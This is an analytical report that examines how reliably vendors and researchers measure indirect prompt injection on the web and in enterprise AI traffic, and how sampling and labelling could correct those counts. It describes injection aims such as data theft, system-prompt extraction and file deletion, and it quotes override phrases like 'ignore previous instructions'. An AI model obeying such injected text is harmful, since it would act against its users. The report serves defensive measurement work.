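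### Google's scan of archived web pages

In April 2026, Google described a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. Google searched snapshots from Common Crawl, an open archive that stores a new snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month, for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Its language model Gemini then judged the purpose of each matching passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

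The later stages were necessary because most pages that contain these phrases are harmless research papers, tutorials and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had the same problem when they searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends with a page, as a real injection. They reviewed all the other matches, about 23,300, and confirmed only 32%.

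Detections in Google's malicious category, which includes attempts to steal data and to destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google got this figure by repeating its scan on stored snapshots, which is a stronger design than comparing a live filter's counts from two different months. If the same search ran on both snapshots, a new detector version cannot explain the rise. Growth in Google's customer base cannot explain it either, because the pages come from an archive. Attackers also could not probe the scan and adjust a page until it passed, as they can with a filter that returns an error message. If Google later finds that its phrase list was poor, it can extend the list and search the November snapshot again.

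The design allows several other explanations, and Google published too little to rule them out. It gives no counts and doesn't say whether the 32% increase is adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If the snapshots grew from 2.2 to 2.9 billion pages, a raw count would rise by about 32% even if injections were no more common.

The 32% rise could also be due to chance, since Google calls the number of data-theft attempts small. If cases occur independently, a rise of that size falls outside the usual 95% range of chance variation only when the earlier month had about 90 or more cases. A rise from 25 to 33, for example, would fall within that range.

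Cases on the web are not independent, though, because site owners copy one text across many pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages (about 8 in a million) from only 285 sites. One template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages of two sites. If one such site drops out of the next month's crawl or changes its page design, the page count can move by hundreds. A comparison between months should therefore count sites as well as pages, and Google doesn't say which it counted.

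Keeping the phrase list the same also does not keep the scan's sensitivity constant. Suppose the number of malicious injections is the same in both months, but more of them copy wording from well-known examples, so the share containing a listed phrase rises from 50% to 66%. Detections then rise by 32%. If attackers move to unusual wordings instead, detections fall while attacks continue. Google acknowledges that its approach might miss uncommon phrases.

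Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or ask crawlers to stay away, which excludes most social media from the scan. Site owners who object to bots enough to plant instructions against them may also be the most likely to turn crawlers away. Google describes searching the source code of pages and the plain text extracted from it. A search limited to those would have missed the 5,408 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in HTTP headers, which made up 45% of the Common Crawl total.

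Unless the counts were tiny, the 32% increase is fair evidence that familiar malicious wording became more common in one archive over three months. It is poor evidence for the size of any increase in attacks. Google reported an uptick "in detections", which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described as a sharp uptick in malicious activity.

### Check Point's fivefold rise

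Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, lists as a main finding that indirect prompt injection "is on the rise". It bases this on detections of long malicious payloads (the text that carries an attack), which rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Detections of short payloads stayed broadly level. The data come from Check Point's own security products, so the detector was running live on customers' traffic.

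It is unclear which rate rose fivefold. Check Point Research writes in one place that detections of long payloads approached 1% "of everything observed", which makes all prompts the denominator. But its chart plots a "median detection rate" for each payload size, which could mean the flagged share of long inputs only. The median could be over customers, days or something else. The chart doesn't give the cut-off between short and long payloads, the number of prompts or the number of customers.

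The choice of denominator matters because long inputs were becoming more common. Check Point explains that prompts grew to include whole web pages, documents and the output of other tools as companies adopted AI agents. If long inputs rose from 4% of all prompts in March to 20% in May, and the detector flagged 5% of them in both months, flagged long inputs would rise from 0.2% to 1% of all prompts. If the flags were correct, more attacks would have reached customers' systems, but only because those systems were reading more text. An individual document would be no more likely to contain an attack in May than in March.

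A change in customers could have the same effect. Suppose the median is taken over five customers with detection rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.0% and 1.2%, which gives 0.2%. If two customers join with rates of 1.1% and 1.3%, the median rises fivefold to 1.0%, although no existing customer's rate has changed. New customers in 2026 probably include companies that run agents on large documents, and Check Point doesn't say whether it followed the same companies from March to May.

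The report also doesn't include whether the detector stayed the same. The flat line for short payloads suggests that the vendor didn't lower the threshold for everything, since that would probably have raised both lines. But a vendor might well improve its handling of long inputs alone, because detectors are often weak on them, and this would raise only the line for long payloads. Such an update could also add false alarms, as the change from Prompt Guard to Prompt Guard 2 did on long documents in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

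Even if attacks in long inputs did increase, they may not be indirect. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection because attacks hidden in documents tend to arrive with the rest of the document. But people also type or paste long jailbreaks with elaborate role-play and invented rules. A filter placed inside an agent could often check this directly by recording whether each flagged text came from the user or from a file or web page.

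These figures therefore do not show that indirect injection is rising, though it may well be. In the body of the report, Check Point more carefully describes the pattern as "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat. The pattern is equally consistent with longer inputs, new customers or a better detector.

Check Point also cites outside research as evidence of the same trend, including the scan by Khodayari and colleagues. That scan covers one snapshot of Common Crawl, so it cannot show an increase. Check Point also misreports the result, saying that a scan of 1.2 billion addresses found roughly 15,300 injections. Those addresses yielded 12,075, and the rest came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers searched for the phrases directly. The study's abstract puts the two numbers in one sentence, which makes the mistake easy.

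### High-risk prompts

Check Point Research also reported that "high-risk" prompts rose from 2% to 4% between October 2025 and May 2026. It defines these as prompts in which staff share sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data with an outside AI service, so the figure is not a count of attacks. Check Point explains in a blog post that most of this exposure comes from ordinary approved use.

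The figure is a share of prompts, so the denominator is clear. A raw count would have risen by a quarter between December and May simply because the average user went from 56 prompts to 70. The customer mix is again undisclosed. Between January and May, 5.91% of prompts in business services were high-risk, but only 0.65% in information technology. If Check Point had customers in only these two industries, and business services grew from 25% to 65% of the prompts, the overall rate would go from 2% to 4% with no change in either industry's rate.

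A shift between industries is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate within business services also rose, from 5.50% in January to 6.98% in May. However, Check Point writes that the overall rate had stabilised by the later months. If so, rates in other industries must have fallen or the mix must have changed.

Regional trends can depend heavily on which months are compared. Check Point reports a 13% rise in Latin America in five months, from 3.68% to 4.15%. In the three months between, the rate stayed between 3.47% and 3.7%, so the whole rise came in the final month. Europe has the highest regional rate, at 3.95%, and Asia-Pacific the lowest, at 2.88%. Check Point finds Europe's position noteworthy, given its strict privacy laws. But a detector 1.4 times as good at recognising sensitive data in European languages as in Asian ones would produce about the same gap even if the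 true rates were equal.

### Why the rankings of attacks disagree

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, published a breakdown of the aims of indirect injections it had found on websites. The most common was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and bypassing AI content moderation (9.5%). Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for Forcepoint, covers ten verified cases found through hits on four trigger phrases. Check Point reviewed attacks on its customers in late 2025, and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* gives the period as 30 days.

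| Source | Material inspected | Method | Commonest aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Web pages in Palo Alto's product data; number and period not given | Palo Alto's own detection | Irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) |
| Google | Common Crawl snapshots | Known phrases, Gemini, human review | No shares; mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation and deterring AI agents |
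| Khodayari and colleagues | Half a Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | 3,963 phrases, then review | Disruption of the AI system (57.8%) |
| Sewani | Live websites; number not given | Four phrases, then analysis | No shares; ten cases, including fraud and data theft |
| Check Point Research | Customers' AI applications | Not given | Extracting the system prompt |

The biggest difference comes from where the researchers looked. Obtaining the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, was the most common goal in the attacks on Check Point's customers, but it was the aim of only 9 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. A person typing into a company's chatbot can learn the instructions by reading its answer. The owner of a web page doesn't normally see what a visiting AI system writes, and would need to have the system send the information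 somewhere.

Differences in how the reports define categories account for much of the remaining disagreement between them. Unit 42 reports visible plain text as the most common delivery method for injections, at 37.8%. It ranks first partly because Unit 42 splits concealed text into many methods, including text in HTML attributes (19.8%) and text hidden by the page's styling (16.9%). The methods other than visible text total 62.2%, so they would have ranked first if Unit 42 had used only two categories, visible and other. Khodayari and colleagues did make that division, and found about 70% of injections in parts of a page that browsers never display. More than half of the injections they found were in HTTP headers, for which Unit 42 has no category.

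Data destruction is second in Unit 42's ranking. The nearest category in the academic scan is command injection, which includes orders to delete databases or files and makes up 1.0% of the injections. Unit 42's share is fourteen times as large, and labelling alone can't explain that gap. Dangerous websites are probably over-represented in Unit 42's data, because Palo Alto's products exist to find them and Unit 42 describes the injections as the work of malicious websites. Labelling must also play some part. One of Unit 42's examples tells an AI system to stop scraping the page and also to delete its files. Unit 42 classifies it as data destruction and denial of service, but another researcher could reasonably call it a protest against scraping.

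Unit 42 ranks an injection's severity by its intended effect, reasoning that defenders can seldom see which injections succeed. It therefore rates a command to delete a database "critical" even if no AI system would obey it. Google found similar commands, thought the simple ones unlikely to work, and concluded that most came from site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would obey injected commands, running 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading a page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

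Judging intent is harder still when the evidence is a line of hidden text. One of Sewani's ten cases appears under a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to make the text look like a developer's note to anyone inspecting the code. A simpler reading is that a developer wrote the text as a joke. The same text could have gone under harmless pranks in Google's scheme.

### Pages, sites and prompts

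A ranking also depends on the unit researchers count. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,141 injections meant to protect personal information and 2,051 meant to protect copyright. But the first kind appeared on 1,501 sites and the second on only 357, because copyright notices tend to come from a few large publishers that repeat them on every page.

Unit 42 doesn't say whether its shares refer to pages or to prompts, and gives no total for either. One scam advertisement in its data contains 24 injections, all meant to get the advertisement past an AI reviewer. If the shares refer to prompts and there were about 250 prompts, this advertisement alone would account for the entire 9.5% under content moderation.

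Without the total, readers also can't judge whether the ranking is reliable. Data destruction leads content moderation by 4.7 percentage points. With 100 cases, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and it would take about 400 independent cases to be reasonably sure which is more common. Irrelevant output has twice the share of any other category, so its lead is less likely to be chance.

Sewani's ten cases prove that web pages with prompt injections exist, but they cannot support a ranking. Sewani doesn't report how many pages Forcepoint searched or how many hits it rejected, and he notes that the trigger phrases are also common in blog posts and vendor documentation about prompt injection. One site, which tries to make AI agents send a payment, is on both Forcepoint's list and Unit 42's, so adding the two reports together would count it twice.

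The capture–recapture formula from the résumé study doesn't work for the Forcepoint and Unit 42 lists, because both companies chose cases that made good illustrations, not random samples. Forcepoint lists 10 sites, Unit 42 lists 16 addresses, and one site appears on both lists, so the formula would estimate 160 sites in all. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 285 sites in Common Crawl alone.

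The reports partly agree on which categories are common and which are rare. Nonsense and disruption lead in both Unit 42's data and the academic scan, and pranks are prominent in Google's data. Data theft is rare in both Common Crawl searches, with 13 cases out of 15,387 in the academic one. But those two searches share an archive and a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

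Searching for phrases also influences what researchers conclude about technique. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the AI system's current task and that 54 templates cover 95% of cases, which they interpret as a small set of reusable patterns. Sewani infers from text shared between sites that somebody is supplying organised tools. But a search for variants of "ignore previous instructions" will return texts that try to replace the current task, and those texts will look alike. These scans would miss an injection written as a polite note to the reader without any of the listed phrases.

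For the same reason, Google's search gives only weak support to its remark that attackers do not yet seem to use the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Google did not see these methods in significant numbers, but it was searching for popular phrases, which a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid.

### The 340% increase

Many articles repeat the claim that prompt injection attacks rose by 340% in a year, which would make them 4.4 times as common. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, attributes the figure to a report that the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, announced on 1 April 2026. He says the CIS took it from "industry threat intelligence" for the last quarter of 2025. If he is right, the CIS was repeating a count from a source that remains unnamed.

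The Center for Internet Security's (CIS) own announcements do not support his claim. *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) contains neither the 340% figure nor any count of attacks. The CIS summary of the report, *Prompt Injections* (2026), calls the attacks "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments. It bases this on the wide adoption of AI, the weakness of the models and the intentions of attackers, not on a measured increase. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which goes through the report's contents, does not include the 340% figure either. The only large growth figure there is for the share of state technology chiefs whose staff use generative AI every day, which rose from 53% to 82%.

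Another page, *ai threat landscape 2026*, gives the same 340% but credits it to the detection engine of its publisher's own platform, supported by incident reports from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Two unrelated sources are unlikely to have arrived at exactly the same number, so one writer probably copied it from another and the attribution changed along the way. Without a document that shows who counted what, in which traffic and with which detector, the 340% is not evidence, and readers have no good reason to rely on it.

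Kelly attributes another figure to the CIS, that about two thirds of successful attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours. Any such statistic includes only attacks that were eventually discovered, so the true share that stays hidden for that long must be higher.

### Counting flaws instead of attacks

Some growth figures count the vulnerabilities that researchers find. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, reports that prompt injection vulnerabilities rose 540% in one year on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers to find flaws, and presents this as a surge in attacks on AI systems in use. But the number of reported flaws depends on how many researchers look for them, how much companies pay, and how many companies include AI products in their programmes. When a company first invites researchers to test its chatbot, the flaws they find raise the total, even though the testing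 may make its customers safer.

The same can happen with ordinary software. Suppose AI tools make flaws easier to find, and the number recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. The increase doesn't mean programmers made more mistakes, because many of the flaws could have been there for years.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. The steady percentage doesn't show that the danger stayed the same. The count of exploited flaws can also miss some, because it includes only exploits that someone noticed. Anyone reading a report on AI filters should look for both the total and the percentage, since neither is enough alone.

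Lists of incidents are even less suitable for measuring growth. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns that its regular round-up of major AI incidents is "not designed to be an exhaustive report". Its edition for the first quarter of 2026 covers 101 days, from 1 January to 11 April, so at the same daily rate it would show about 12% more incidents than a 90-day quarter.

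### Separating a change in attacks from a change in detection

The most informative check is to run one version of the detector on stored traffic from both periods. Suppose a vendor had kept the long inputs from March and May and could run both its old and its new detector on them, with these results:

| Share of long inputs flagged | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| March inputs | 0.20% | 0.80% |
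| May inputs | 0.25% | 1.00% |

The flag rate on the live dashboard rose fivefold, from 0.20% in March with the old detector to 1.00% in May with the updated one. The change in traffic accounts for a factor of 1.25 (down either column), and the update accounts for a factor of 4 (across either row). A vendor with these numbers should publish a 25% increase.

An operator can do this only if it has kept the traffic, and many cannot or will not, because prompts contain private information and some filters discard content by default. An easier substitute is to run the same set of known attacks and harmless documents through the live filter every month. If the flag rate on this fixed set jumps in April, the detector has changed, even if the release notes list no change. This test does not measure how much the change affected real traffic, because real traffic differs from the fixed set.

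A report should also define the denominator and give its size. The definition matters because "flagged long inputs as a share of all long inputs" and "flagged long inputs as a share of all prompts" can move in opposite directions. With the size, a reader can work out how far chance could have moved the result. When one sender or website can supply many items, the report should also give the number of senders or sites.

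The simplest way to check whether new customers caused a trend is to calculate it twice, once for all customers and once for only those present in every month. If the two trends agree, new customers are not the cause. Customers who stayed may still have changed how they use AI, for example by connecting an agent to their email. Separate figures for chat prompts, documents and tool outputs would show that. The same check for an archive such as Common Crawl is to follow only the sites that appear in every snapshot.

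Google's scan meets the requirement to re-run on stored data. To meet the others, Google would only need to publish its counts and scan a fixed set of sites. Check Point could probably do most of this from its own records.

A trend that passes all these checks still describes only the attacks that the detector can recognise. If attackers switch to wordings that neither the old version nor the new one catches, both columns of the table will show a fall. HireEZ's rate also fell in 2025, when applicants had either become more cautious or learned to hide their text better.

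## Measuring by random sample instead of by flag

A random sample of all traffic can include attacks that the filter missed, because the filter's verdict doesn't affect which items are selected. The operator draws items from everything the filter inspected, labels each by a slower and more reliable method, and uses the share of attacks in the sample to estimate their prevalence. The job site Indeed does something close to this by running a language model on 5% of each day's résumés.

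The drawback is that a random sample contains few attacks, because attacks are rare. In the running example, a sample of 10,000 requests contains about 10. An operator who found exactly 10 could say only that the month's total was probably between about 480 and 1,840, and halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many labels. Sampling more heavily where attacks are likely helps, but only if it doesn't distort the estimate.

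### How Pinterest draws its sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this. It estimates the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy, so a post that nobody saw counts for nothing. The system has run daily for over a year, in four steps:

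1. Give every item that someone viewed that day a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. Items without a score get the day's median, and a small constant added to every score keeps all weights above zero.
2. Draw items at random, with chances proportional to their weights.
3. Have a language model read each item alongside the written policy and return a verdict with a short reason.
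4. Divide each item's views by its chance of selection, and calculate what share of the resulting total belongs to violating items.

The last step corrects the bias introduced by the first two. Suppose 100,000 items have one view each, and 1,000 of them have a risk score ten times that of the rest. A sample of 1,090 would contain about 100 high-scoring items, each representing 10 items, and 990 others, each representing 100. If the language model finds 20 violations among the high-scoring items and one among the others, the raw share is 21 in 1,090, or 1.9%. Weighting each violation by the number of items it represents gives 20 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 300 in 100,000, or 0.3%.

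Across three policies, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But giving the score too much weight makes the estimate less precise. When the score was raised to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring violations had such small chances of selection that each one drawn changed the estimate substantially. Even in the small example above, the single low-scoring violation supplies a third of the total.

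The estimate stays comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds, because it doesn't use them. A lower threshold would raise the number of removals at once, but the measured prevalence would fall only if users saw fewer violations. The risk score affects which items the language model reads but not its verdicts, and dividing by the chance of selection cancels that effect. An outdated risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't create a false trend. When the researchers made the score much worse at telling violations from harmless items in another simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while its interval widened by 63%.

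A filter operator could use the same design with the filter's own score. The operator would count how many times a text arrived instead of how many views it got, so 10,000 copies of one prompt would need a single label. Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, never to act on content. An operator who did the same would also avoid giving attackers the feedback they get from a block.

### Why the labeller's false alarms matter more than its misses

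The labeller is itself a detector with a sensitivity and a false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 views go to violating content, a prevalence of 0.1%:

| Labeller's sensitivity | Labeller's false positive rate | Violations found | False alarms | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 900 | 0 | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% |
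| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 0.15% |

If 1,000 of a million views are violations, missing a tenth of them lowers the estimate by a tenth, and missing all of them lowers it to zero. False alarms can raise the estimate to many times its true value, because they come from the other 999,000 views. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand nearly doubles it. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity. They treat any sudden rise in prevalence as suspect, so they label the same items again and send the ones that most influenced the estimate to specialists. The specialists usually find that the false alarms are borderline cases, not plainly harmless content.

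Measuring the false positive rate also takes many labeled items. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Pinterest decides how many labels to check mainly by how many harmless items it needs. It reports the measured prevalence internally without correction until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that prevalence, and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula.

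Changing the labeller can move the estimate as much as a real change on the site. For one policy, the language models that Pinterest tried ranged from 14 percentage points less sensitive than a single human reviewer to 4 points more sensitive. Human labels also vary in quality, and a majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer. Pinterest therefore keeps the same model version where it can, and sometimes relabels older samples after a policy change.

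With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest's researchers calculate that they can detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. They call the formula behind these figures a best case. In many policy areas the daily estimate varies mainly because of inconsistent labelling and shifts in what people post, and a larger sample doesn't reduce either.

### What it costs to audit the misses

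In the running example, the filter missed 400 attacks among 998,401 unflagged requests. Suppose the operator kept the text and the scores, and splits these requests into 10,000 that scored just below the threshold and 988,401 that scored lower. The near-threshold group holds 300 of the misses and the low-scoring group 100, though the operator doesn't know this. A reviewer labels 500 requests drawn at random from each:

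| | Near-threshold | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 988,401 |
| Actual misses | 300 | 100 |
| Requests labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Misses the reviewer can expect to find | 15 | 0.05 |
| Requests that each labelled one stands for | 20 | 1,977 |
| Total misses compatible with the expected result | about 180 to 490 | 0 to about 5,900 |

The near-threshold estimate is good. The reviewer finds 15 missed attacks, each representing 20 requests, which gives an estimate of 300 misses. The reviewer will almost certainly find none among the low-scoring requests, but a clean sample of 500 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 5,900 attacks. In the one audit out of twenty that did find a low-scoring miss, the estimate would rise by nearly 2,000.

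Adding the two groups together shows that the filter caught 600 attacks and missed somewhere between 180 and 6,400, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 9% to 77%. If the operator had spread the 1,000 labels evenly over all unflagged requests, then two times out of three the sample would have contained no misses, and the upper limit on total misses would have been about 3,000. Splitting the sample therefore gives a much better estimate of the near misses but a worse upper limit on the total.

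A reviewer would have to label about 4,900 random samples and find no attacks to put an upper bound of 600, the number the filter caught, on the low-scoring attacks it missed. Estimating the actual number, 100, to within about 50% would take roughly 150,000 labels, because the reviewer would need to find about 15 of the missed attacks. At a minute each, that is 2,500 hours. A language model could do the labeling, and Pinterest labels similar numbers. But with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would report about 150 false alarms along with at most 15 missed attacks. A person could check these in an afternoon.

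The language model may share the filter's blind spots, as the two résumé detectors probably did, so it should be given more information than the filter had, such as the decoded file, the rest of the conversation and a record of what the AI system did next.

The even split of labels was also based on the assumption that most misses score close to the threshold. Biswas's tests give reason to doubt this, because the detectors gave missed attacks scores near zero. If all 400 misses were among the low-scoring requests, the near-threshold sample would contain none of them, and the operator might wrongly find that reassuring. The operator can use other signals to choose better groups to sample heavily, such as requests that a second detector flags, file types that the filter can't read, or accounts whose earlier requests the filter blocked. The operator must also sample the remaining requests, because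 they will include the attacks nobody thought of.

### Corrections from partial labels

Few operators have labelled close to 150,000 items. Most published corrections start from a flag rate and a modest set of labelled items, and their accuracy is limited by how those items were chosen.

*How much malware is out there, anyway?*, an early example from the security company Sophos, estimates how much malware the company's machine-learning detector missed in customers' files during one week in May 2020. Sophos' data scientists picked a possible malware rate, simulated the number of detections it would produce, and kept the rate if that number was close to the real one. After many rounds, the rates they had kept showed which values were plausible. In a made-up example where a disease test with 95% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate returns 2,029 positives among 35,000 people, this method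 estimates that about 3.04% have the disease, which matches the Rogan–Gladen formula. The advantage of simulating is that the estimate reflects uncertainty about the detector's error rates.

The detector had missed around 40,000 malicious files. Malware probably made up between 0.06% and 0.6% of all files, with a median estimate of 0.4%. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about error rates, which Sophos estimated from files that appeared both in customers' traffic and in its labelled collection. Those files are not a random sample. Analysts are more likely to have labelled well-known malware, and the detector probably catches more of it than of new malware, so 40,000 may be too low.

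In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills for AI agents from two marketplaces and flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. Two researchers also labeled 200 skills by hand. The scanner had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula moved the estimate only to 26.5%, with a range of 23% to 30%.

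Scanner counts can still need a large correction. The formula implies about 1,340 false alarms and 1,440 misses, which nearly cancel. With these error rates, the raw figure is exactly right when 25% of skills are vulnerable, and the share here happens to be close to that. If only 1% of skills had been vulnerable, the same scanner would have flagged 6.6%.

The 200 skills also deliberately over-represent flagged ones, which makes the scanner look more sensitive than it is. The researchers tried to adjust for this by giving all vulnerable skills one weight and all others another. Such weights cannot change the share of vulnerable skills caught, yet the reported share rises from 82.5% to 83.8%. Pinterest's method would instead weight each skill according to its chance of selection. Of the 60 flagged skills in the set, 52 were vulnerable, which scales up to about 7,040 of the 8,126 flagged skills.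 Of the 140 unflagged ones, 11 were vulnerable, which scales up to about 1,810 of the remaining 23,006. Together, these estimates put 28.4% of all skills as vulnerable, which is still within the published range but makes the correction six times as large as the published one.

The scanner flagged prompt injection in 0.7% of all skills in the marketplaces. Reviewers found it in 37 of the 200 labelled skills, and the scanner had caught 29 of those. Those 29 are 14.5% of the labelled set, about 20 times the marketplace rate. Oversampling flagged skills in general can't explain this gap, because only one flagged skill in 39 had a prompt injection flag. Either the set was chosen to include many obvious injections or the scanner behaved differently on it, so the measured sensitivity of 78% for prompt injection can't safely be applied to the 0.7%.

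### A sample of 120 unflagged files

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) checked both what a scanner had flagged and what it had passed. The scan covered 248,817 files of code from 14,353 servers in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol, the common interface that AI applications use to reach outside tools. The scanner raised 4,719 findings and reported a high-severity problem on 11.1% of servers. Kraishan labelled 42 findings from each of seven classes of problem and, after removing false alarms, estimated the true share at 7.6%.

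Kraishan also read 120 files without findings and judged that 2 had a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%). Nearly all the files are unflagged, so if the 120 were a random draw, each would stand for about 2,000 files, and about 4,100 files would have a missed problem (interval about 1,200 to 14,500). The scanner's real findings number only about 2,600 to 3,200, depending on how one averages the precision of the seven classes. Kraishan nevertheless calls the miss rate small and treats his corrected figures as slight underestimates.

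Kraishan reports that the scanner caught between 94% and 100% of the problems in each class in the labelled sample. Both misses were cases of "token passthrough", in which a server forwards a user's credential to another service. The sample contained 33 correct findings of this kind and 2 misses, so 94% is right for the sample. In the registry, however, the scanner flagged token passthrough on just 98 servers, while the 2 misses represent thousands of files, so it may well have missed most cases there. Two misses are too few to estimate how many, and reading a few hundred more unflagged files would have been more useful than reading the last few dozen flagged ones.

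The scanner also found no "tool poisoning", which means hiding instructions for the AI system in a tool's description. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers are affected, but that limit accounts only for chance, not for cases the scanner missed. He had no flagged cases to check, so the scanner's sensitivity to tool poisoning is unknown. He acknowledges that it would miss disguised instructions. Liu and colleagues' skill study cites earlier research that reported tool poisoning on 5.5% of such servers. Differences between the detectors probably explain much of the gap.

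### A judge that reported zero

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people read every conversation in several batches of test orders placed with a restaurant chain's AI agent. The agent's developers relied on an automatic check that used a language model as a judge to catch the agent's mistakes. In one batch, people identified 9 recurring problems, and the check had caught 2 of them. In the next batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, but the readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooling several batches, the researchers put the share caught at about 18%.

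When the check reports failures in a batch, dividing the reported rate by 18% estimates the true rate. If it reported failures in 10% of conversations and never raised a false alarm, the true rate would be about 56%. The researchers warn that this is only a rough guide, because they measured the 18% on recurring problems rather than single conversations. For the batch with no reported failures, the formula gives zero, as it would for any filter that flags nothing, and only the human readers could show that there were defects.

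The zero occurred because the software that decided whether a conversation failed used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the language model's scores or notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about a suspected fault in 125, but the automatic check passed all of them. An operator whose filter reports zero should therefore first send it a known attack to see whether a detection can reach the dashboard.

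The readers missed defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Most of the differences were real defects that one person had overlooked. The test conversations were generated and gave extra weight to complicated orders that the check handles badly, so it may catch more than 18% of defects in customers' real orders.

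### Error rates have to come from the same traffic

Lee and colleagues prove that a detector's error rates, measured once on a convenient set, can safely be reused if its verdict depends only on whether an item is an attack and on nothing else about the item. The correction based on those rates then stays valid even if the share of attacks changes. To meet this condition, a filter would have to catch every kind of attack equally often. Real detectors can be far from doing so. PIGuard, for example, caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 2% on another.

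In Fiedler's biology test, where shared error rates reversed the comparison, a true lead of 4.8 percentage points became a deficit of 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Fiedler also tried an alternative, known as prediction-powered inference, that starts from labels on each model's own answers. In a filter's terms it reads:

prevalence = share of attacks in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample)

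The estimate comes from the labelled sample, and the flags only correct for chance differences between the sample and all traffic. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen requests contain 10 attacks (0.1%) and 20 flagged items (0.2%). Only 0.16% of all traffic is flagged, so the sample contains too many flagged items and probably too many attacks. The correction is scaled by a factor λ, which depends on the detector's quality and is about 0.37 for the example filter. The estimate becomes 0.1% − 0.37 × 0.04%, or about 0.085%. If the detector is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the sample's own attack rate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero. In the biology test, this method put the right model ahead, but by about three times the true margin.

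Error rates measured on deliberately hard cases are especially unsuitable for corrections. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test set for one policy, several labellers had false positive rates 2.7 points below a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would produce 27 false alarms for every real violation. The test set is presumably much harder than ordinary content, and Dobi and colleagues use a random part of the daily sample to measure the error rates they would need for a correction. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly warns that error rates on OpenAI's own tests do not represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

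### Prevalence and the "proactive rate" on social platforms

Social media companies have published both kinds of figure for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports prevalence as a share of views. It also reports a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. Like the blocked share of detections, the proactive rate leaves out whatever was missed. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and found 950 of them before users reported them, the rate is 95%, whether it overlooked 10 other violating posts or 100,000. Prevalence would be much higher in the second case.

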